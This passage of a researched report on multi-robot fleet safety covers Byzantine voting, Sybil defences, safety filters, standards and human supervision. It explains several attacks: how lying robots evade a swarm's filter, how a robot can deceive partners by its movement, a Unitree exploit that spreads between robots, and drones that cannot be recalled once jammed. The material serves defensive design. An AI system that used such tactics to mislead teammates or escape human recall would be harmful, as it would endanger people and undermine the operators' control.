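This limit applies when robots can misreport each other's messages and all messages arrive within a known time. Digital signatures prevent misreporting, because C can't forge a signed message from A. If messages also arrive on time, the honest robots can agree on what a sender said no matter how many others are Byzantine. If delays have no known limit, the 3f + 1 requirement applies even with signatures.

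Robots can agree and still be wrong, as when ten robots choose the same wrong route because they share a bad map. The limit is also on the number of faulty robots, not the number of causes, so a fleet of ten that can tolerate three Byzantine robots has no protection against a bad update that affects all ten.

### Voting robots out

Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues tested a swarm that could remove its own members (*Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO*, November 2026). The robots estimated the share of white tiles on a floor and recorded their estimates on a blockchain, a shared record that no single robot controls. About every eight minutes, each voting robot submitted a list of suspects, and the swarm removed any robot that appeared on at least half of the lists. One or more new robots then joined, some of which could also be Byzantine (faulty or malicious).

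An earlier method accepted only estimates within 10 percentage points of the swarm's current average. A lying robot can get around this filter by always reporting 9 points below the average, which gradually drags the average down. Once the average falls below 15%, the filter rejects an honest report of 25% because it is more than 10 points away. Zakir and colleagues therefore let each robot judge suspects privately, so that a liar couldn't look up the threshold and stay just inside it.

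In simulation, the swarm was better at removing robots that always reported 0% than at removing subtle liars. When subtle liars were present from the start, they still made up around a third of the swarm, and the vote also removed more honest robots. The white tiles were clustered, so honest robots in different places saw different amounts of white and could look suspicious. Results improved when newcomers had to contribute ten valid estimates, instead of one, before they could vote. This requirement matters because the Byzantine robots also voted, and tried to remove the honest robots whose estimates were closest to the average.

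### When the liars are in the majority

Comparing robots' data works only if most of the data are truthful. An attacker can defeat this with a Sybil attack, in which one robot poses as several. In *Safe Multi-Robot Collaboration With Uniform Exclusion Using Trust*, Kaminsky, Vékássy and colleagues (2026) tested a defence that doesn't need an honest majority. Five honest robots had to agree on a direction of travel while three hostile robots posed as nine.

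The honest robots judged each sender partly by the physical properties of its radio signal, which can show that several supposed robots share one transmitter. Each observation gave a trust value, but a single value could easily be wrong, so a robot ignored a sender until it had enough observations to be confident that the sender's average trust value was above one half. Repeated checks normally increase the chance of accepting a bad sender by luck, so Kaminsky and colleagues used a statistical test that limits this chance over the whole task.

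Without protection, the robots adopted the hostile heading and crashed. The researchers compared their method with an earlier one on the same recordings from 35 physical trials. The new method never trusted a hostile sender. The earlier one used an average of 70.3 hostile messages per trial before excluding their senders, and in every trial the robots' final heading was outside the range of the honest robots' starting headings.

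This safety takes time. When the chance of wrongly trusting a given sender was limited to 5%, the robots needed an average of about 40 observations per sender to classify everyone correctly. With a 1% limit, they needed about 51. Until then, honest robots ignore some of each other's messages, which could be a problem if two of them are already holding a beam.

The method also depends on a detector that does better than chance. A detector that looks for several identities on the same transmitter would not flag a genuine robot with a dirty camera, so a fleet would still need to compare the robots' data.

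### A flaw that could spread between robots

In September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in robots made by the Chinese company Unitree. It affected two four-legged models and two humanoids, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*. An attacker within wireless range could take complete control of a robot. That robot could then automatically find and take over other Unitree robots nearby.

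The researchers had first contacted Unitree in May and published their findings after it stopped replying. Nine days after the disclosure, the company said it had completed most of the fixes. In August 2026, *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) described newly discovered flaws in Unitree's G1 humanoid that could also let an attack spread. Another researcher, Olivier Laflamme, had tested this on only two robots in one room, so it is unknown how far an attack would spread through a fleet. Unitree had fixed part of the problem on its servers, but Paganini expected the flaws in the robots' own software to take longer to fix.

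Flaws like these undermine both spare robots and voting. A spare of the same model could be vulnerable as soon as it came within range, and the number of hostile robots could grow from one to a majority of the team. An operator can reduce the risk by isolating the robots' networks, turning off wireless links the robots don't need, and installing fixes promptly.

### Would coordinating by motion help?

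Robots that coordinate by watching each other avoid some of these problems. A network failure doesn't stop them from coordinating, and no teammate can send them false messages. A Sybil attack becomes much harder, because the attacker would need a separate robot body for every fake identity.

Robots that coordinate without exchanging messages can still share other weaknesses. They may have wireless links for set-up, software updates or calls for help, which an attacker could use. They may also run identical neural networks and so share any flaws in them. Because they rely on cameras, smoke or a lighting failure could disrupt both their work and their coordination, whereas robots that communicate by radio could at least warn each other.

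A hostile or faulty robot can also mislead its teammates by the way it moves. The learned policy that Doshi and colleagues tested usually followed a cooperative partner to an unusual handover position, so it might also follow a hostile or faulty one to the wrong place. Reasoner and Bezzo's search robots turn away from a teammate that appears somewhere unexpected, so a hostile robot could send them away from the task by appearing where they don't expect it.

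A robot must take a detour to deceive a partner by its movement, but the detour can be short. In the earlier example with two bed corners, a robot heading for the second corner could travel only 0.8 metres farther than necessary and make its partner 89% confident that it was heading for the first. The partner could protect itself by waiting for more evidence before committing, but it would then respond more slowly to honest teammates too.

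A team whose robots coordinate only by observing each other's motion also has few ways to deal with a member that may be faulty. A robot that detects another behaving oddly can't share its observations, call a vote or tell the others to ignore that robot. Each robot has to detect the fault from its own observations, and one that missed the odd behavior may keep following the faulty robot.

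## Stopping a fleet and keeping people safe

In March 2018, a 63-year-old worker entered an area with three industrial robots to adjust a sensor, asked the operator to restart the robots, and watched two full cycles to check the repair. During the third cycle, the worker stepped into one robot's space, and its descending arm struck and killed them, according to The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm*. Nine months earlier, another worker had entered a robot's enclosure to adjust guide rails. The robot started its cycle and pinned the worker against a conveyor, according to The Machine Record's *Employee Is Injured When Pinned By Gantry Robot*.

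Neither accident involved an unattended fleet, but both workers had gone in to adjust something, and a site without operators would still need such visits. People would enter rarely, often because something had already gone wrong, and perhaps alone. If a robot pinned someone who was alone, no colleague could press the stop button or call an ambulance, so the robots would have to detect the person, stop and call for help themselves.

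Makers of humanoids know of no one their robots have killed or seriously hurt, according to Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*. This is weak evidence of safety, because few humanoids are at work yet and some work behind barriers. Some humanoids now weigh nearly 200 pounds (about 90 kilograms).

### When cutting the power makes things worse

A robot arm bolted to the floor has a simple safe state, a condition it can enter after a fault without endangering anyone. It brakes its joints, cuts the power and stays where it is. The engineers' association IEEE (2025) points out in a report on future standards for humanoids that this does not work for a robot that has to balance, because it may topple even with every joint locked. The average humanoid in IEEE's survey weighed 66 kilograms and was 163 centimetres tall, so it could land on anyone within about 1.6 metres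 of its feet.

An earlier version of Agility Robotics' Digit relied on an external safety controller and would fall if it lost communication with that controller, according to the company's *Built for the Real World*. Agility then put a safety computer on board and added a "category 1" stop, in which the robot comes to a controlled halt before it cuts the power. According to Mint, the German company Neura says its 80-kilogram humanoid first tries to recover its balance after a fault and collapses onto itself if that fails.

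| Robot | If the power goes off at once | A safer way to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed arm with brakes | It holds its pose | Cut the power |
| Humanoid | It falls | Put down any load, sit or kneel, then cut the power |
| Two robots carrying a beam | One or both ends drop | Lower the beam together, let go, then cut the power |
| Flying drone | It falls | Land, then cut the power |

Robots that share a load need a coordinated stop. Suppose two humanoids are each supporting half of a 20-kilogram beam when one detects a fault. If it lets go, its end drops and the jolt may pull its partner over. To stop safely, the pair should:

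1. stop walking and hold the beam still;
2. check that nobody is underneath;
3. lower both ends at the same speed;
4. let go only when the floor is carrying the weight;
5. sit or kneel, and then cut the power.

If the check in step 2 finds a worker lying under the beam, the whole plan changes, and the robots should hold the beam up and call for help for as long as their batteries last. IEEE also warns that the movements a humanoid makes to stay upright during a stop, such as recoiling, can create new hazards.

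Robots that exchange messages can announce each step. A pair that coordinates by motion needs a convention. For example, a robot with a fault could stop, hold its end of the load level and turn on a red light, and a partner that sees the light would do the same. Neither approach helps if one robot suddenly loses all power, so each robot needs a backup battery, or brakes that can hold its end for a few seconds.

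Designers also have to decide which robots a stop should affect. Robots holding the same beam must stop together, but a robot at a separate conveyor can usually carry on. Stopping the whole fleet can be dangerous, as it was when Baidu's robotaxis halted in traffic in Wuhan.

### A filter between the policy and the motors

A fleet should rarely need an emergency stop if its robots avoid dangerous situations. Learned policies can't guarantee this, so some designers put a safety filter between the policy and the motors. The filter checks every command and changes it only as much as safety requires.

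Many filters use a control barrier function, a method whose main theory appears in *Control Barrier Functions* (2019). The designers choose a function h(x) that gives each state x a safety margin. The safe set contains every state in which h(x) is at least 0. The margin may shrink as the robot moves, but only at a limited rate:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h).

Here α is a function that equals zero when h is zero and increases with h. The margin h is therefore allowed to shrink quickly while it is large but not at all once it reaches zero, so a robot that starts in the safe set stays there. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) gives the filter in a compact form. Out of all the commands u that satisfy the condition, the filter picks the one closest to the policy's command, u_policy, by minimizing ‖u − u_policy‖².

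For example, a robot is driving at speed v straight towards a person who is standing still d metres away. It can brake at up to b = 2 metres per second squared and must stay at least half a metre from the person. It might seem natural to use h = d − 0.5, but the motors cannot change the robot's position directly. They change its speed, and the position follows later. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains that a barrier condition has no effect if the command does not appear in it. The margin therefore has to include the braking distance:

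h = d − 0.5 − v²/(2b).

If α(h) is simply k times h, the condition limits the robot's acceleration a to

a ≤ b (k h/v − 1).

Suppose the robot is 3 metres from the person and moving at 2 metres per second. Its braking distance is 1 metre, so h is 1.5. With k at 1 per second, the limit is 2 × (0.75 − 1) = −0.5, so the robot has to brake at 0.5 metres per second squared or harder. If the policy commands acceleration, the filter replaces the command with gentle braking. If the policy already commands enough braking, the filter changes nothing. Once h reaches zero, the limit becomes −2, which is full braking.

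The number k sets how early the filter intervenes. In the same situation, k = 0.5 would make the robot brake at 1.25 metres per second squared, while k = 2 would still allow it to speed up. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) uses the equivalent number in its filter to adjust how early it intervenes. Early intervention gives a smoother ride and more time to correct small errors, but a robot that slows down whenever someone is in view will get less done.

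### What the guarantee depends on

The mathematics guarantees only that the calculated margin stays above zero. Whether the person is safe depends on several assumptions, each of which can fail in the braking example:

- **Sensing.** If the robot's cameras place the person half a metre too far away, the robot may stop at the person's toes.
- **The model and the brakes.** Suppose h has just reached zero, with the robot 1.5 metres away and moving at 2 metres per second. If a wet floor halves its braking, it will hit the person at 1 metre per second.
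- **The person's behaviour.** The robot needs a second to stop from 2 metres per second. Somebody walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second covers 1.5 metres in that time. To allow for this, the robot would need a gap of 3 metres instead of 1.5.
- **The teammates' behaviour.** Two robots driving towards each other at 2 metres per second can stop half a metre apart if they both start braking at a distance of 2.5 metres. If only one brakes, they collide.
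- **The starting point.** If someone steps out from behind a shelf 1 metre ahead, h is already −0.5 and the guarantee does not apply. A robot should therefore approach blind corners slowly.

*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) stresses that the safe set must also leave out every state that counts as a failure. The margin in the example covers only collisions, and braking at 2 metres per second squared might tip a humanoid over. A second barrier function could protect the robot's balance, but it could forbid the hard braking that the first requires. The designers would then have to set a lower top speed, so that the robot never reaches a state where the two conflict.

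A robot can also stay safe but make no progress. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) shows that a safety filter can create unwanted resting points, where it counteracts the policy's forward commands and the robot stays put, as well as loops that the robot follows indefinitely. In a fleet, these would be deadlock and livelock, and an unattended robot would need to detect that it was stuck.

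### What standards and law cover

Safety standards for robots developed around machines that can't fall over. The new edition of ISO 10218-1, the standard for industrial robots, covers only workplaces that the public can't enter (ISO, 2025). It treats the robot as an incomplete machine, and a second part covers integrating it into a workplace. A proposal on the website of BSI, the British standards body, notes that neither part addresses the risks of a robot that moves around. The standard for driverless industrial trucks addresses mobility but excludes robots that balance actively.

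A new standard, ISO 25785-1, should fill this gap. It covers industrial robots that need active control to stay upright, whether they have legs or wheels. By mid-2026 it had reached the committee-draft stage, according to ISO, and Mint reports that it should be published by mid-2028. A second part will cover how companies set up these robots for particular jobs. Like ISO 10218-1, the draft applies only where the public has no access, so neither would cover robots making a bed in a private home.

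Balance is also hard to certify. Existing standards rate a safety function by its probability of a dangerous failure per hour, which suits a switch or a brake. IEEE argues that this works poorly for balance, because a humanoid can fall without any component failing, such as when a box it is carrying shifts. A success rate in realistic tests would be more informative, but IEEE found no standard test methods for balance.

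The US standards series R15.08 addresses fleets of industrial mobile robots. A part published in 2026 sets out the responsibilities of the companies that use them, according to ANSI, the American standards body. IEEE notes that the first part could also apply to legged robots, but that it considers only one cause of tipping, a load that is too heavy or too far from the base.

China's first six national standards for humanoids take effect on 1 April 2027. Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) reports that they recommend a top speed of 0.5 metres per second near people. At that speed, the robot in the braking example would stop in about 6 centimetres, compared with a metre at 2 metres per second. A speed limit does much less to protect people from a robot falling on them.

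Standards are generally voluntary, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) is binding law. It applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces the Machinery Directive. It does not cover robotaxis, which come under the rules for motor vehicles. It sets requirements for "autonomous mobile machinery", meaning mobile machines that carry out their essential safety functions without constant interaction with an operator. A warehouse humanoid would probably qualify. Such a machine must work in an enclosed zone, detect nearby people, animals and obstacles, or do both if the risk assessment shows that both are needed.

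The machine must also have a supervisory function "where relevant". This function lets a person remotely receive alerts and stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position. The supervisor doesn't have to watch all the time, but the machine must not be able to operate when the function is inactive. The rule therefore seems to prohibit many fleets from running without an available human supervisor, although manufacturers may argue about when the function is relevant. It could also force every robot on a network to stop at once, including those carrying loads together, if a lost connection makes the function inactive.

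Several other requirements bear directly on unattended fleets:

- A robot must not drop what it is holding when the power or the network fails.
- If machines work together, stopping one must also stop the others wherever it would be dangerous for them to continue.
- After a normal stop, the machine must cut the power to its motors. A humanoid would first have to reach a posture it can hold without power. If there is an operational reason to keep the power on, the machine has to monitor the stop.
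- A robot must not change its own safety settings while it learns, if the change could be hazardous.
- Robots travelling to a charger by themselves must not endanger people or other machines on the way.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a European law in force since 27 July 2026, moves the technical rules for high-risk AI in machinery from the AI Act to the Machinery Regulation, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains. The European Commission must write these rules by 2 August 2028. Until then, a camera system that uses a neural network to detect people must meet the regulation's general safety requirements.

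### How many robots one person can help

If the law or the operator keeps a supervisor, the fleet needs to know how many robots that person can look after. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measured a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long it can work usefully without attention. The number of robots one person can run is called the fan-out, and it is roughly

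fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1,

where the interaction time is how long the person spends helping a robot each time. If a robot works alone for 20 minutes and then needs one minute of help, the fan-out is 20/1 + 1 = 21. While the operator helps one robot, the other 20 are working.

Both numbers depend on the interface as well as the robot. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, developed a way to measure how the interface and the robot's autonomy affect the time an operator has for other robots. If the operator in the example needs an extra minute to work out what each robot was doing, the interaction time doubles and the fan-out drops to 11.

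The formula also assumes that the robots take turns needing help. If they need it at random moments, some will have to wait. If each robot works alone for an average of 20 minutes and then needs an average of one minute of help, a standard queueing calculation gives a mean wait of 3.2 minutes in a fleet of 21. On average, between three and four robots would be idle, instead of one. With ten robots, the mean wait would be about 40 seconds.

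A shared fault that stops all 21 robots at once is far worse, because the last one waits 20 minutes for its minute of help. Waymo's remote staff faced a similar surge of requests during the San Francisco power cut. An operator who plans staffing from the average number of requests will have too few people when many robots need help at once.

Fan-out also measures lost work, not danger. A robot that has pinned someone must not wait behind 20 robots with jammed packages, so urgent calls need their own queue and preferably their own staff.

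### Should a person stay involved?

People are too slow for many of the decisions that keep others safe. If a supervisor takes 1.5 seconds to react, a robot moving at 2 metres per second travels 3 metres before it starts to brake. A filter that checks commands 50 times a second lets the same robot travel about 4 centimetres between checks. Supervisors also stop paying close attention when nothing happens for hours, and they can't help if their link to the robots fails. Each person who stays on a dangerous site also needs protection.

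Even a supervisor standing next to a robot can lose control of it. At a demonstration in China, a humanoid kicked the remote controller out of its engineer's hands, according to Khaama Press' *Humanoid Robot Kicks Engineer During Live Demonstration in China, Raising Safety Concerns*. The engineer had to retrieve the controller before bringing the robot under control. Nobody was hurt, and the cause of the kick is unknown. A robot designed to stop when it loses contact with its controller would be safer if the controller broke, but this controller may have kept working after the kick, in which case that safeguard would not have stopped the robot.

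The best argument for keeping people involved is that designers can't foresee everything. In Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, the researcher Alexander Robey says that shutting a robot down at preset limits was often enough when engineers could anticipate most of the risks. Robots that follow open-ended instructions in changing surroundings will meet situations for which nobody set a limit. A person can react to a strange smell or a shout from the next room without having planned for it. At Ocado's warehouse in Andover, an engineer noticed the fire after the detection system had failed.

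Somebody also has to be responsible for the decision to keep a fleet running. A company can't pass that responsibility to its robots, and it shouldn't pass it to a supervisor who lacks the time to prevent an accident or can't see enough of what the fleet is doing. That would give the company someone to blame without making anyone safer. A supervisor needs enough information to judge the situation and the authority to stop the fleet, even when stopping it costs the company money.

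The two sets of arguments are mostly about different decisions. A robot should handle anything that must happen within a few seconds, such as braking for a pedestrian. A person should decide whether to restart after an injury, or whether a fleet with a run of near misses should keep operating. The European rules similarly require a machine to perform its own safety functions even while it follows a supervisor's orders. Emergencies that unfold over a minute or two are harder to assign. A worker trapped under a robot needs help quickly, but a remote supervisor with 20 other robots may not be able to respond in time, and the robot may not understand the situation well enough to act alone.

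None of these European safeguards apply to armed drone swarms, because the regulation excludes weapons and machines designed for military or police use. Losing contact is also a more serious problem for them. A warehouse robot that loses contact can stop and wait, but a drone that breaks off whenever an enemy jams its radio is of little military use, so its designers have a reason to let it continue. If the drones coordinate by watching each other, jamming may not stop the attack but can block an order to cancel it, leaving a commander who learns that the target is a hospital unable to call off the drones.

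### Working out what happened afterwards

When two robots drop a beam, an investigator needs to know what each one was responding to. If the robots exchange messages, the record may show that one sent "ready" before the other had a grip. If they coordinate by watching each other, there is no such record, and the investigator has to work out from camera images what each robot's neural network reacted to. Several explanations may fit, as they did for the bed-making video.

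A message log is also an incomplete record, because it shows what a robot sent but not why, and a learned policy may not have used the messages it received. Some robots that work without messages are quite easy to audit. Reasoner and Bezzo's search robots, for example, calculate explicit beliefs about their teammates, so they could store each belief and the decision that followed from it.

A learned policy like CHORUS has no such list of beliefs. To make up for this, each robot could record:

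- the exact images and joint readings that the network received;
- the commands it produced, and any changes the safety filter made;
- the version of the software, and the random noise from which the policy generated its actions;
- the scores from its failure monitors;
- the time of each entry, on a clock that all the robots share.

With this record, an investigator could feed the same images back into the network and check that it produced the same commands. The investigator could then change one thing, such as showing the partner's gripper open instead of closed, and see whether the robot still lifted. The shared clock matters because the order of events may decide which robot was at fault. If two clocks differ by half a second, the log may show the wrong robot lifting first.

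A robot with three cameras that each store ten 50-kilobyte images a second produces about 130 gigabytes a day, and a fleet of 20 such robots would fill about 950 terabytes in a year. To save space, a fleet could keep the commands and scores permanently but save images only from the minutes around an alarm. It would then have no images of the failures its monitors missed, so it should also save images from some randomly chosen minutes without alarms.

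People working near the robots have to interpret them in real time. Cohen and colleagues tested written text, lights, sound and body movements as signals for this purpose. Even robots that exchange no messages could display their next action on a screen and log what they displayed.

The European Union's regulation already requires machines whose behaviour can change through learning to keep data on the decisions of their software-based safety systems for a year. Machines must also log which versions of their safety software the owner has installed, and keep that log for five years. These provisions give an injured worker no right to see either record, because both exist only so that authorities can check whether the machine complies with the regulation. The records may also omit the most useful evidence. A policy that lifts a beam too early might not count as a safety system, and the robot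 would then have to record what its filter did but not why the policy lifted the beam.
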